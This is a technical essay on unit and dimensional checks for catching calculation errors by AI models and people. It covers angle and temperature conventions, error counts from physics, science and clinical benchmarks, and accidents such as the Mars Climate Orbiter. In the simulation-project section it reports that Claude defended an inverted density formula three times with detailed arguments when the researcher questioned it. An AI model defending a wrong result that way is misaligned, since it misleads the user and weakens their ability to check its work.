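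Treating angle as a dimension also causes false alarms. The usual equation for the speed of a point on a wheel is v = rω, but with angle as a dimension, the right-hand side is in metre-radians per second. The checker rejects the equation until someone rewrites it as v = rω/θ. Quincey would let people keep the familiar equations as long as they state the convention, but unit-checking software needs the full versions.

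A check that treats angle as a dimension still misses some errors. If a program uses a frequency f in place of ω in the full formula for the centrifuge, rω²/θ², the check detects the error because the radians don't cancel. But if the programmer writes rf², there are no radians to cancel, and the formula passes even though it lacks the factor of 4π².

Mohr and Phillips would also keep the radian as a unit, but they define a hertz as one cycle per second, or 2π radians per second. Frequency and angular frequency then have the same dimension but different scales, so a unit checker can convert one to the other. Under Quincey's proposal, the two quantities have different dimensions, so equating them is an error.

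Some metrologists oppose any change. *Comment on 'Angles in the SI'* (2020) objects that nobody can define a right angle independently of the other base units. It adds that radius, diameter and circumference are all in metres, and nobody asks for a "radial meter". Quincey and Burrows (2019), in *The role of unit systems in expressing and testing the laws*, support the new dimension because angular momentum is conserved separately from linear momentum, which they think means a system of units needs angle as well as length.

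For checking a model's work, it matters more whether giving angle a dimension catches enough errors to justify the false alarms than whether angle "really" has one. The comparison with radius and diameter seems to me to support the reformers, because confusing those two is one of the errors in the table that pass both checks.

### Temperature readings

A unit check can miss errors caused by the offset between Celsius and kelvin readings. If a gas warms from 10 °C to 20 °C at constant pressure, its volume grows by about 3.5%, because the ratio of 293 K to 283 K is about 1.035. A program that divides the Celsius readings instead calculates that the volume doubles. A checker that treats °C as another name for the kelvin accepts this result.

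mp-units' *temperature handling*, a guide to a C++ library, explains that the library rejects the expression `20 * deg_C` because it could mean a reading or a difference, and the programmer has to state which. The choice also affects conversion to Fahrenheit, as mp-units' *working with temperatures* shows: a reading of 0 °C is 32 °F, but a change of 1 °C is a change of 1.8 °F.

The library also forbids adding two readings, which causes a false alarm when a programmer calculates an average the usual way. The formula (10 + 20)/2 correctly gives 15 °C as the average of 10 °C and 20 °C, but the programmer has to write 10 + (20 − 10)/2 instead.

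Automatic conversion can avoid some error messages, but it risks producing a wrong result that a unit check would miss. By default, the Python library Pint raises an error for 1/T when T is a temperature in Celsius. With an optional setting, it converts to kelvins first, so 25.4 °C gives 1/298.55. But in another example in the documentation, multiplying 25.4 °C by 10 and then by a metre gives 527.15 kelvin metres, whereas converting to kelvins first would give 2,985.5. The library evidently calculates 25.4 × 10 = 254 °C and adds 273.15 only when multiplying by the metre. Both answers have the same unit, so a unit check can't show which one the programmer wanted.

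### Logarithms, percentages and counts

Logarithms cause both false alarms and missed errors. The expression ln p₁ − ln p₂, where both p's are pressures, is valid because it equals ln(p₁/p₂), but a dimensional check rejects it for taking the logarithm of a pressure. Checks can miss errors after a program has divided a pressure by a unit and taken the logarithm. The base-10 logarithm of atmospheric pressure is 5.01 if the pressure is in pascals and 2.01 if it is in kilopascals. Both are pure numbers, so neither a dimensional check nor a unit check can detect the error if one is used in a later formula that requires the other.

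Checks mostly miss errors involving percentages, because a program may store 5% as 5 or as 0.05, and both are dimensionless. A unit checker can treat "percent" as a unit with a conversion factor of 0.01, but only if the percentages are labeled.

Unit checks can miss errors involving counts for a similar reason. Mohr and Phillips describe a detector that registers one in ten radioactive decays. If it registers 73 counts per second, the sample has 730 decays per second. In the SI, both rates are "per second" and the detector's efficiency is a pure number, so a unit check doesn't detect a failure to divide by 0.1. If "count" and "decay" were separate units, the efficiency would be 0.1 counts per decay, and leaving it out would cause a unit mismatch.

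NIST reserves the hertz for periodic events and the becquerel for radioactive decays, although both mean "per second". An ordinary dimensional check therefore misses the error when a program gives a frequency in becquerels. The C++ library mp-units prevents this error by tying each unit to one kind of quantity (*systems of units*).

### Missing constants

Physicists often choose units in which the speed of light c is 1 and leave c out of their equations. Energy, mass and momentum then have the same dimension, and speed has none. This makes a dimensional check much weaker. The kinetic energy of a slow object is ½mv², but the incorrect formula ½mv³ also passes, because v is a pure number. If the reduced Planck constant ħ is 1 as well, length and time have the dimension of inverse energy, and the dimension of any mechanical quantity is a power of energy.

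Checking an equation written with c = 1 against ordinary SI dimensions can cause a false alarm. The relation E² = p² + m² between energy, momentum and mass is correct when c = 1, but it fails the check because the SI version is E² = p²c² + m²c⁴. Quincey and Burrows warn that you can't undo this simplification by replacing 1 with c, because the short equation doesn't show where the c's belong.

If a checker has the ordinary dimension of each symbol, it can find the power of c missing from each term of a formula written in natural units. But it must first establish that the author was using natural units. If it inserts c into an ordinary formula, it will turn the incorrect kinetic energy ½mv³ into ½mv³/c, which has the dimensions of energy, and accept it. For a car at 30 m/s, the resulting energy is ten million times too small.

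Empirical formulas also hide constants. Doctors estimate the surface area of a patient's body in square metres as

0.007184 × W^0.425 × H^0.725,

with weight W in kilograms and height H in centimetres. As with the tide formula, a checker that treats 0.007184 as a pure number raises a false alarm, and one that lets the constant have any unit also accepts the formula with the two exponents swapped. The way out is to give the constant a fixed unit, taken from the original source. The check then rejects swapped exponents, and a unit check also rejects a height in metres.

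### Finer dimensions

Many errors pass a dimensional check because two different quantities share a dimension. Giving those quantities separate dimensions can expose such errors. For example, a cannonball fired over flat ground travels a distance 2vₓvᵧ/g, where vₓ and vᵧ are its horizontal and vertical speeds at launch. The wrong formula 2vₓ²/g passes an ordinary check. It fails if horizontal and vertical length are separate dimensions, as in the rescaling test for the MOM6 ocean model, because it then gives a horizontal length squared divided by a vertical length, while the correct formula gives a horizontal length.

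Treating horizontal and vertical lengths as separate dimensions causes a false alarm when someone calculates a cannonball's total speed, √(vₓ² + vᵧ²), because the formula adds a horizontal quantity to a vertical one. In general, splitting a dimension works well if correct calculations rarely combine the quantities it separates.

Money and chemicals often meet this condition. Trail of Bits gives each type of token its own dimension. In the SI, a gram of nitrogen per cubic metre has the same dimension as a gram of oxygen per cubic metre, but aquakin, a Python library for modelling reactions in water, gives nitrogen, oxygen and organic matter separate dimensions and warns if a formula adds one to another.

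The formula S/(K + S) describes how bacteria slow down as their food runs out. S is the food's concentration, and K is the concentration at which the bacteria work at half speed. If a model pairs the K for nitrogen with the S for organic matter, the formula passes an ordinary unit check because both are concentrations, but aquakin reports a mismatch.

The library's unit check is lenient in several ways to avoid false alarms. It is optional and never stops a model from loading. It skips units that are missing or that it can't read. It also allows a formula to add a number without units to a concentration, because modellers often add something like 10⁻⁶ to avoid dividing by zero. This means it also misses a 5 added by mistake. These choices are sensible for a tool that has to work on existing models, but each one lets some errors through.

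Reactions routinely convert one substance into another. For example, when bacteria grow, some of the nitrogen in the water becomes part of their cells. aquakin therefore leaves these conversions out of its unit check and tests separately whether the reaction conserves each substance.

Separating kinds of length is harder to justify. mp-units' *Systems of Quantities* describes a `Box` built from a length, a width and a height. All three are in metres, so swapping width and height passes an ordinary check and produces a box of the wrong shape. Separate types for width and height would catch this. But a program that rotates boxes has to turn widths into heights, and the programmer would have to explicitly allow each conversion.

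Torque and energy may not need separate dimensions to be told apart. *Magnitudes Reborn* (2019) argues that they differ because torque is a vector and energy is a scalar. A checker that distinguishes vectors from scalars would then reject their sum. However, programs often store only the magnitude of a torque, and the checker then can't distinguish it from energy.

Finer dimensions also require more labels. McKeever cites an experiment by Ore in which people chose the correct unit for a variable only 51% of the time and took an average of 136 seconds per correct label. People would presumably take even longer to identify which kind of metre a variable holds.

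More specific labels can also be wrong in more ways. McKeever addresses the turbine error by putting the energy formula in a function whose inputs and result have named kinds. In his example, the function that calculates kinetic energy labels its result with the name he uses for torque. His checker accepts this because the variable that receives the result has the same wrong label.

### Limits, conservation and size

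Other quick checks catch some of the errors that a dimensional check misses. *CMPhysBench* (2025), a test of condensed matter physics, recommends that models check conservation laws and limiting cases, as well as dimensions and units, while they work.

A limiting case is a situation where the answer is obvious. A grain with the same density as the water shouldn't sink, but the formula that neglects buoyancy and √(2gr) both give it a speed. A grain denser than water should sink, but a formula with the densities reversed makes it rise. A wrong constant passes every test of this kind, because multiplying the speed by a positive number doesn't change its direction or whether it is zero.

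Conservation laws can catch wrong constants. At a steady speed, the grain's momentum doesn't change, so the drag on it, 6πμrv, must equal its weight minus the buoyancy. At the correct speed of 2.25 mm/s, both quantities are about 1.06 × 10⁻⁹ N. The wrong constant gives a speed of 0.56 mm/s, at which the drag is only a quarter of that. The balance also catches the reversed densities, the neglected buoyancy, the formula √(2gr) and the arithmetic slip.

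However, this check uses the same inputs as the original calculation. If a solver uses the diameter as the radius in both, or enters millimetres as metres in both, the forces still balance at the wrong speed. The check also can't show that the 1 mm grain is too large for the slow-flow assumption, because the drag formula depends on that assumption too.

Conservation laws belong to a wider group of checks that compare separate quantities in a model's output. *The Novelty Horizon H_N* (2026) applies several of these checks to circuit data generated by language models. Resistance must equal voltage divided by current, and three formulas for power must agree. Suppose the output lists 12 volts, 2 amperes and 5 ohms. Every unit is right, but the resistance should be 6 ohms, and the three formulas give 24, 20 and 28.8 watts.

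Checking the size of an answer catches large errors, including some in the inputs. A calculated sinking speed of 2,250 m/s for a silt grain must be wrong, because it is faster than sound travels in water. An error of a factor of four is much harder to spot without knowing roughly how fast silt sinks. Models also have more trouble with small errors. In *MedPhysBench*, GPT-6 Luna found 93% of the planted errors that changed the result by more than 20%, but 64% of those that changed it by less than 5%. The second figure is rough because only 22 errors were that small.

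These checks require more knowledge of the problem than a dimensional check does. Someone has to know that equal densities are an informative case, or that the forces must balance. *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?* (2025) found that models could analyse special cases to some extent when told to, but were weak at choosing useful ones. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer hold. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing the cases in advance, such as equal densities or zero gravity, and evaluating the model's formula for each.

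## How often models make errors that a check would detect

A check is useful only if models make the errors it can detect. Unit and scale errors make up less than 1% of a model's mistakes in some published studies and more than a third in others, largely because the studies count different things.

### Graduate physics problems

*CMPhysBench* has 520 graduate-level questions. In 2025, researchers gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, 17 models' wrong answers to these questions along with the reference answers, and GPT-4o sorted the errors into eight kinds. The table shows the results for five of the models.

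| Model | Wrong concept or physical model | Mathematical or logical error | Unit or dimensional error | All labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 325 | 105 | 2 | 464 |
| GPT-4o | 294 | 110 | 4 | 426 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 231 | 134 | 6 | 388 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 172 | 106 | 3 | 318 |
| o3 | 147 | 116 | 4 | 296 |

The 17 models together had 49 unit or dimensional errors among 6,476 labels, or 0.8%. No model had more than six, and three had none.

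These counts are probably too low. GPT-4o could give an answer several labels, but it can't have done so often, because OpenAI's o3 got at most 29% of the questions right, which leaves roughly 370 wrong answers, and has only 296 labels. If a model drops a length while rearranging an equation, the result has the wrong dimension, but GPT-4o may have labelled the mistake only as a mathematical error.

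GPT-4o also graded these answers unreliably. Its grades had a rank correlation of only 0.56 with the ratings of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The published error counts may contain a copying mistake, since o3-mini and o4-mini have identical numbers for seven of the eight kinds of error.

One of the questions asks how long a particle of mass M lives before it decays into two identical particles of mass m. The answer is

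τ = 8πM / (μ²√(1 − 4m²/M²)),

where μ is the strength of the interaction. Both o3 and DeepSeek-R1 wrote 32π in place of 8π. They had missed a factor of 2 that arises because the two particles are identical, and the calculation squares that factor. Gemini 2.5 Pro got the question right and ended its answer by confirming that the result has the dimension of time. The same test would have approved the other two models' answers.

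### Answers wrong by a factor of 100

One analysis seems to show a very different mix of errors. In *Grounding LLMs in Scientific Discovery via Embodied Actions*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on SciBench, a set of 580 problems from ten college textbooks in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The model got 437 right (75%), and graduate students in physics and applied mathematics sorted its failures by cause.

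| Class | Definition | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning error | Wrong concept, wrong formula or wrong quantity reported | 52.9% |
| Scale mismatch | More than 100 times too large or too small | 35.7% |
| Precision | Off by 5% to 20% | 10.0% |
| Sign | Right size, wrong sign | 1.4% |

GPT-5.2 gave 143 wrong answers, but these percentages exactly match 37, 25, 7 and 1 cases out of 70, so the analysis seems to cover only about half the failures. Twenty-five scale mismatches would be 4% of all 580 problems, or about 9% if scale mismatches were equally common among the remaining failures.

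The questions account for part of the difference from CMPhysBench. SciBench requires numerical answers, and any number can have the wrong power of ten. CMPhysBench also has many numerical answers, but others are formulas, and its prompt limits models to the symbols in the question. SciBench's largest group of problems is from physical chemistry, where solvers often have to convert between units such as atmospheres and pascals, whereas many of the field theory problems in CMPhysBench use natural units, which leave little to convert.

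The definitions probably matter more. "Unit or dimensional error" names a cause, while "scale mismatch" describes how far off the answer is. Many other mistakes can make an answer wrong by a factor of 100. For example, writing exp(10) instead of exp(−10) changes the result by a factor of almost 500 million, and no unit check can detect it. "Scale mismatch" also leaves out many unit errors, such as mistaking km/h for m/s, which changes a speed by a factor of only 3.6.

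Some of the 25 mismatches may not be errors. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the class with a ball thrown upwards at 20 m/s. GPT-5.2 answered that the ball returns to the ground after 4.04 seconds, and the reference answer is 0.68 seconds. The annotators concluded that the model had used the Moon's gravity, but on the Moon the ball would take about 25 seconds. On Earth it takes 2 × 20/9.8 = 4.08 seconds, so the model was within about 1% of the right answer to the problem as printed. The model's answer and the reference answer also differ by a factor of only six, which doesn't meet the definition of the class.

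Another of their examples is an answer of 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ where the reference is 2.6. If the model gave a length in metres and the reference is in ångströms (1 ångström is 10⁻¹⁰ metres), the two are equal. Zhang and colleagues report that some SciBench problems leave the unit unclear and that a few reference answers are wrong. One reference gives a probability of 0.9 that two events both happen, although one of the events has a probability of 0.5.

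Neither set of labels shows how many errors a checker would have flagged, because a reasoning error can pass or fail a unit check. In one SciBench problem, a clown juggles four balls and handles one every 0.9 seconds. Each ball must stay in the air while he handles the other three, which takes 2.7 seconds. A model first used 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 seconds and got a throwing speed of 17.7 m/s instead of 13.2 m/s. This error passes a unit check because the number of balls has no units. Dividing g by the time instead of multiplying would also have been a reasoning error, but a unit check would have caught it. Neither team ran a checker on the wrong answers, which would be necessary to measure recall.

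### The same problem in smaller units

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems by changing only the units in a question. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 short word problems and rewrote many of them with the same quantities in another notation, such as a fraction instead of a decimal or centimetres instead of metres. Five open-weight models answered the questions: a small Qwen3.5 model, two compressed versions of a larger one, GPT-OSS-20B and Mistral Small 4.

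The unit test converted the quantities in 1,000 problems to a smaller unit but still required the answer in the original one. Mistral Small 4 got 98.0% of the problems right before the change and 69.9% after it. The other four systems got between 97.1% and 99.9% right after the change.

Of Mistral's 301 errors, 265 (88%) were off by an exact power of ten: 96 by a factor of 10, 70 by 100 and 99 by 1,000. One problem was to find the total length, in metres, of 11 boards that were each 330 centimetres long. Mistral correctly calculated 3,630 centimetres but gave its final answer as "3630 meters" instead of 36.3.

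Checking the unit of the final answer alone would not catch this error, because the question asked for metres. Checking the working as well would catch it if the working showed 3,630 centimetres on one line and 3,630 metres on the next. But Mistral's typical answer to these problems was 11 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), which leaves almost no room for working, while the other systems typically used between 53 and 205 tokens. Mistral may have skipped the conversion, although Atta-Duncan cautions that the answers don't reveal the model's internal process.

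Accuracy also depended on the type of problem. Mistral got 98% right when adding two volumes, but only 44% when multiplying a length by a number of items. Those multiplication problems and another type, about a fraction of a tank's capacity, account for 253 of the 265 power-of-ten errors. A single figure for "unit-conversion accuracy" therefore depends heavily on the choice of problems.

Fractions were harder than units for the Qwen models. Writing 3/4 of a litre instead of 0.75 litres lowered their accuracy by 6 to 8 percentage points. A unit check can't detect the resulting errors, since the unit is the same in both versions.

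The experiment also shows that a grader can mark correct answers as wrong. Atta-Duncan's original grading program couldn't parse answers such as "1.494 x 10^4 liters", so Mistral scored 0.5% on the problems with scientific notation. With a corrected program, the same answers scored 99.6%. Someone classifying the original failures by cause might have concluded that the model couldn't handle powers of ten.

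Atta-Duncan also compared a model's answers to different versions of a question, which resembles the rescaling test for programs. Each comparison used three versions and normally took the majority answer. The versions disagreed in 122 of 1,200 comparisons, but the chosen answer was wrong in only one of those, so the other 121 disagreements were false alarms. However, almost none of the chosen answers were wrong, so there were few errors to detect.

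### Clinical calculations

Doctors use formulas that require each input in a particular unit, but patient notes don't always use that unit. In *From Scores to Steps*, Wang, Xia and colleagues (2025) studied 940 such calculations, including estimates of kidney function. They used a language model to label the errors, and an answer could have several labels. The table shows the counts for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, when it reasoned step by step.

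| Kind of error | Labels |
|---|---|
| Wrong or invented formula | 757 |
| Arithmetic | 426 |
| Missing variable | 308 |
| Wrong clinical interpretation | 305 |
| Wrong value, unit or date taken from the notes | 301 |
| Unit conversion | 204 |
| Missing adjustment for sex, age or similar | 148 |
| Rounding | 11 |

Unit conversion accounts for 8% of the labels, about ten times the share of unit and dimensional errors in CMPhysBench. The two figures come from different models as well as different subjects, so the gap can't be attributed to the subject alone.

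In one example, a patient's blood contains 134 micromoles of creatinine per litre. If a model puts 134 into a formula that expects milligrams per decilitre, the input is about 88 times too large, since the correct value is 1.5. Even a dimensional check could catch this, because the SI treats amount of substance and mass as separate base quantities. In SciBench, an answer wrong by a factor of 88 would be slightly too small an error to count as a scale mismatch.

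The boundaries between these categories are also unclear. Wang and colleagues count a misread unit as an extraction error and a missing conversion as a unit error, but the same wrong number could come from either. They compared their automatic labels with medical experts' labels for six kinds of error, which didn't include unit conversion, and found average agreement of 73% to 90%.

Giving the model the right formula reduced its unit-conversion errors from 204 to 107. Letting it write and run code, without the formula, reduced them only to 181, probably because running code prevents multiplication mistakes but doesn't show that the formula needs milligrams per decilitre. With both kinds of help, 83 unit errors remained, still 8% of all labels, because the other errors had fallen in about the same proportion.

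### Errors in a long simulation project

Textbook and clinical problems end with a single answer, but in a longer project one wrong number can affect weeks of work. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) describes how a researcher used AI models in April and May 2026 to simulate the growth of graphene, a one-atom-thick layer of carbon, from methane in a hot tube. The researcher had no experience with this kind of simulation. One set of simulations used GPT-5.4 and later GPT-5.5, and the other used Claude Opus 4.6.

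The study describes the mistakes in enough detail to work out which ones a checker would catch. Chiang and He didn't run a checker, so the last two columns of the table are derived from the formulas, assuming that each number has the unit the model gave it.

| Mistake | Dimensional check | Unit check |
|---|---|---|
| Gas density calculated with 1/M in place of the molar mass M | fails | fails |
| Diffusion term with D in place of ρD | fails | fails |
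| Density ρ left out of every term of the methane equation | passes | passes |
| Molar mass of carbon entered as 12 kg/mol in place of 0.012 | passes | passes |
| Gas entering at 14.6 m/s in place of 3.45 m/s | passes | passes |
| Factor (1 − θ) left out, where θ is the fraction of the surface already covered | passes | passes |
| Growth constant 53 times too small | passes | passes |

The second and third rows both involve a missing density. The correct equation for methane has the density, ρ, in every term. When Claude left ρ out of one term, the terms no longer had the same dimension. An equation with ρ missing from every term is still dimensionally homogeneous, and it is the standard equation for a fluid of constant density. Both models started from the constant-density form of the flow term, although the density of the gas fell by a factor of about four as it heated up. In the worst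 case, 73% of the methane seemed to disappear without any chemical reaction, and the result looked like real graphene growth.

The program treated carbon's molar mass as 12 kilograms per mole instead of 12 grams per mole, which made the result wrong by a factor of about 1,000. This is a unit error in the ordinary sense, but it passes a dimensional check because both units have the same dimensions. Comparing the value with a table of molar masses would have caught it.

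GPT's wrong gas speed went unnoticed for at least thirteen prompts. The check at that stage covered the shape of the flow but not its speed. The correct value of 3.45 m/s follows from the flow rate, the pressure, the width of the tube and the gas temperature at the inlet, 300 K. Repeating the calculation with the furnace temperature of 1,273 K gives 14.6 m/s, so GPT may have used the wrong temperature. Both temperatures are in kelvins, so neither a dimensional check nor a unit check can detect the swap.

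A dimensional check would have helped most with the inverted density formula. The correct formula is ρ = PM/(RT), where P is pressure, M is molar mass, R is the gas constant and T is temperature. P/(RT) is in moles per cubic metre, so multiplying it by M, in kilograms per mole, gives a density, but dividing it by M does not. According to Chiang and He, the mistake made carbon cover the surface about 200 times too fast. When the researcher questioned this result, Claude defended it three times with detailed arguments about how fast the reaction should be. A dimensional check would have exposed the error without the researcher having to assess those arguments.

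One researcher did this work on one simulation and also classified the errors, so the two out of seven in the table is not an estimate of recall. Still, the project shows that models from as recently as spring 2026 made true dimensional errors in long coding tasks, although such errors were rare in CMPhysBench a year earlier.

### A benchmark of planted errors

Researchers can plant errors in a test set so that they know how many of each kind it contains. *BioDimBench* (2026) has 500 biomedical problems about doses, dilutions and similar calculations, with 3,000 candidate solutions. A program generated the problems and the wrong solutions from templates. There are five kinds of planted error: arithmetic errors, wrong formulas, wrong units, wrong conversions, and plausible numbers with the wrong unit.

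A grader that compared only the final number with the reference answer caught 60% of the invalid solutions, while one that also compared the unit caught all of them. For example, if the right dose is 350 mg and a solution gives 350 mL, only the second grader rejects it.

The 60% recall probably reflects the design of the benchmark more than the behaviour of any model. The benchmark has six solutions per problem (3,000 for 500 problems), which fits one correct solution and one for each of the five kinds of error. If two of the five kinds keep the right number and change only the unit, a grader that ignores units will catch exactly 60% of the errors. Planting a larger share of wrong-unit solutions would lower its recall.

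Both graders also had the reference answer. Comparing "350 mL" with a reference answer of "350 mg" is much easier than finding an error in the answer to a problem nobody has solved. The perfect score therefore supports the narrower recommendation that anyone grading against a key should also compare units. It doesn't measure how well a unit check works without a key.

### Whether better models make fewer unit errors

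On short problems, dimensional errors were apparently too rare by 2025 to fall much further. CMPhysBench found 2 unit and dimensional errors for Llama-3.1-70B and 4 for o3, too few to show a trend. EngTrace, the engineering benchmark, also found almost none in 2025. In CMPhysBench, conceptual errors fell from 325 for Llama-3.1-70B to 147 for o3 but remained the largest group for both. These results partly fit the natural expectation that dimensional errors will disappear as models improve, leaving mainly scale errors and misunderstandings of the physics.

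Simple unit conversions are also no longer difficult for most current models. The smallest system in Atta-Duncan's experiment, Qwen3.5-4B, solved 99.8% of the problems with changed units. Mistral Small 4, a much larger model, solved 69.9%, so size alone doesn't prevent these errors.

The 35.7% figure for GPT-5.2 overstates the evidence that scale errors persist in stronger models, because the class it covers includes other mistakes and possibly some correct answers. Reasoning errors were still more common in the same analysis. The simulation project adds two clear cases, the molar mass and the gas speed, where the value was wrong but the dimension was right, but it can't show how common such errors are.

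None of these studies applies the same labels to successive generations of models, and the newest model whose errors they count is GPT-5.5. The medical physics test of GPT-6 Luna is more recent, but it measured how well the model found planted errors, not how often it made errors itself. A direct test would give several generations of models the same problems, run one checker on their wrong answers, and count how many it flagged.

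## What accident and loss records show

Accidents and financial losses are evidence of how much damage unit errors do and how they get past the people who should catch them. Benchmarks can't show either, because a wrong answer on a benchmark harms nobody. People made most of the following mistakes without AI, but an AI model helped write the code behind the most recent one.

| Case | Mistake | Size of the error | Dimensional check |
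|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada Flight 143, 1983 | The crew took pounds of fuel for kilograms | 2.2 times too large | passes |
| Mars Climate Orbiter, 1999 | Software took pound-force seconds for newton-seconds | 4.45 times too small | passes |
| Laufenburg bridge, 2003 | Planners gave a height correction the wrong sign | 54 cm | passes |
| A Pennsylvania hospital, 2024 | A nurse reported pounds as kilograms | 2.2 times too large | passes |
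| Moonwell, 2026 | Software took a price in ether for a price in dollars | about 2,000 times too small | fails only if each currency is a dimension |

All of these errors except Moonwell leave the dimension unchanged. Pounds and kilograms both measure mass here, and pound-force seconds and newton-seconds both measure impulse. A unit check could have caught the four errors other than Laufenburg, but only if each number still had its correct unit when it reached the check. In all four, a number lost its correct unit as it passed from one person or program to another.

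### Mars Climate Orbiter

The Mars Climate Orbiter used spinning wheels to control which way it pointed. Sunlight pushing on its lopsided solar panels made the wheels spin faster, so small thrusters fired from time to time to let them slow down. Each firing also pushed the spacecraft slightly off course. A program on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing (its force multiplied by its duration) and wrote it to a file. Navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) used the file to work out the spacecraft's path.

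NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss of the spacecraft to a file that gave impulse in the wrong unit. The specification required newton-seconds, but the program used pound-force seconds. One pound-force is 4.45 newtons, so the navigation software read an impulse of 44.5 newton-seconds as 10 newton-seconds.

Newton-seconds and pound-force seconds both have exponents (1, 1, −1) for length, mass and time, so a dimensional check passes even when one is mistaken for the other. A unit type system would have helped only if it covered the step that wrote the file, because checking the navigation software alone would have found nothing wrong. If that step had accepted only newton-seconds, and the programmers had labelled the thruster data as pound-force seconds, the compiler would have rejected the program.

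The Mars Climate Orbiter's software specification stated the right unit, but the team didn't use it properly when writing or testing the program. The board found no sign of a full end-to-end test. Testing the program with one thruster firing of known impulse would have been enough to reveal the error. NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) blames the loss on this failure to verify the software as much as on the choice of units.

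The navigators could also have compared two calculations of the same quantity. The spacecraft calculated the effect of each firing itself, correctly and in metric units, and sent the results to Earth. Dividing these results by the ground program's would have given about 4.45 every time, a ratio an engineer might well have recognised. But the navigators learned only long after launch that the spacecraft was sending these data.

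Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months of the flight. The navigators started using them in April 1999 and saw within a week that they underestimated the thrusters' effect. The navigators couldn't easily measure the size of the error, because radio signals showed the spacecraft's speed only along the line to Earth and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times as often as the navigators had expected, which gave the small errors more chance to build up.

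Mars Climate Orbiter was supposed to pass 226 km above Mars. In the final week the navigators' estimate fell to between 150 and 170 km, and about an hour before the engine fired it was 110 km. The spacecraft could survive at altitudes down to 80 km. Later calculations with the corrected impulse put the altitude at 57 km. The Los Angeles Times' *Mars Probe Lost Due to Simple Math Error* put the cost of the spacecraft at $125 million.

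### Air Canada Flight 143

On 23 July 1983, a Boeing 767 flying from Montreal to Edmonton ran out of fuel. The captain, who also flew gliders, landed it without engine power on a disused air base at Gimli, Manitoba, and everyone got out safely.

The fuel gauges had been blank since Montreal, so the crew and ground staff measured the depth of fuel in the tanks with sticks and used a table to convert the depth to litres. They then had to convert litres to kilograms, the unit of the flight plan. The 767 was new to Air Canada, and most of the airline's other aircraft used pounds. The man delivering the fuel supplied the usual conversion factor of 1.77, the number of pounds in a litre of jet fuel. The factor for kilograms is about 0.8.

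Lockwood (1985), in *Final Report of the Board of Inquiry*, reconstructed the calculation:

| Step | What they calculated | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the 7,682 litres on board to kilograms | 13,597 | 6,180 |
| Subtract from the 22,300 kg that the flight needed | 8,703 | 16,120 |
| Convert the difference back to litres | 4,916 | 20,036 |

They rounded the result up and added 5,000 litres, a quarter of the right amount. That gave the aircraft 12,682 litres, or about 10,200 kg, less than half of what it needed.

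The result of an automated check would have depended on how the 1.77 was labelled. If the label was "pounds per litre", the calculation passes a dimensional check, because the result is a mass, but fails a unit check, because the result is in pounds and the flight plan is in kilograms. But Air Canada's fuel slip called the factor "specific gravity", which properly means a substance's density divided by that of water, a pure number. A checker that relied on that name would reject the calculation, because litres times a pure number gives litres, not a mass. It would also reject the correct calculation with 0.8 for the same reason.

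The wrong name made a different check possible, because a liquid with a specific gravity of 1.77 is nearly twice as dense as water, and jet fuel is less dense than water. The flight manual gave the right value, 0.80, along with the formula for kilograms, but nobody looked it up.

The crew had the fuel measured again in Ottawa. The captain multiplied 11,430 litres by 1.78, that day's factor for converting litres to pounds, and got just over 20,000. One technician later described this to the inquiry as 20,000 "units of fuel", and another recalled that the captain hadn't said what the figure represented. The figure was about what the crew expected after the flight from Montreal, so they accepted it. Measuring the fuel again could have revealed a leak or a misread stick, but not the wrong conversion factor, because both calculations used it.

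That same morning in Edmonton, a fueller and the previous crew had converted the units correctly, but none of the people who made the calculation in Montreal had been trained in converting them.

Air Canada later replaced "specific gravity" on the fuel slip with "Fuel Weight Conversion Factor", according to FAA's *Recommendations* (2024), a copy of the inquiry's chapter on safety improvements. The airline also required flight crew and maintenance staff to measure the fuel and calculate its weight separately, compare their findings and check for gross errors. These separate calculations are a better safeguard than the repeated calculation in Ottawa, as long as the two groups don't get the conversion factor from the same source.

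### Pounds and kilograms in hospitals

Doctors set many drug doses by body weight, so a weight recorded in the wrong unit can lead to the wrong dose. In autumn 2024, St. Mary Medical Center in Langhorne, Pennsylvania, gave a patient with bleeding in the brain more than twice the necessary amount of an anti-clotting drug. A nurse had reported the patient's weight as 125 kilograms instead of 125 pounds (about 57 kilograms), according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Mary Medical Center gave a brain-bleed patient twice the needed drug* (2025).

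Suppose the dose of a drug is 1 milligram per kilogram of body weight, and a patient who weighs 125 pounds (57 kilograms) is recorded as weighing 125 kilograms. A program that multiplies the dose per kilogram by the recorded weight calculates 125 milligrams instead of 57. The calculation passes both a dimensional check and a unit check because the recorded unit is kilograms, which cancel to leave milligrams.

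A limit on plausible weights wouldn't help much with adults, since plenty of them weigh 125 kg. It works better with children if it accounts for age. Relias Media's *Do you verify patient's documented weight?* describes a child of 23 pounds, or 10.4 kg, whose record said 23 kg. That is an ordinary weight for a seven-year-old but far too much for a one-year-old. The emergency doctor and nurse both missed the mistake, and another nurse noticed the antibiotic dose only when the child was already in surgery. The child was not harmed. The emergency department then disabled the pounds setting on its scales, which prevents this mistake instead of detecting it later.

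Once a wrong weight is in a record, other programs may copy it. *Weighty Mistake*, a case study from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), describes a child who was prescribed twice the right dose. The mother caught the error. If she hadn't, the next prescription would probably have had the same error. The pharmacy's software would probably have received the same wrong weight from the ordering system, so it couldn't have caught the mistake.

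The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory analysed 479 reports of medication errors that involved a wrong weight, and 129 of them (27%) came from confusing pounds with kilograms. So even among errors in a single number, most weren't unit errors. The analysis covers only mistakes that somebody reported, so it doesn't show how often hospitals record a weight in the wrong unit.

### The Laufenburg bridge

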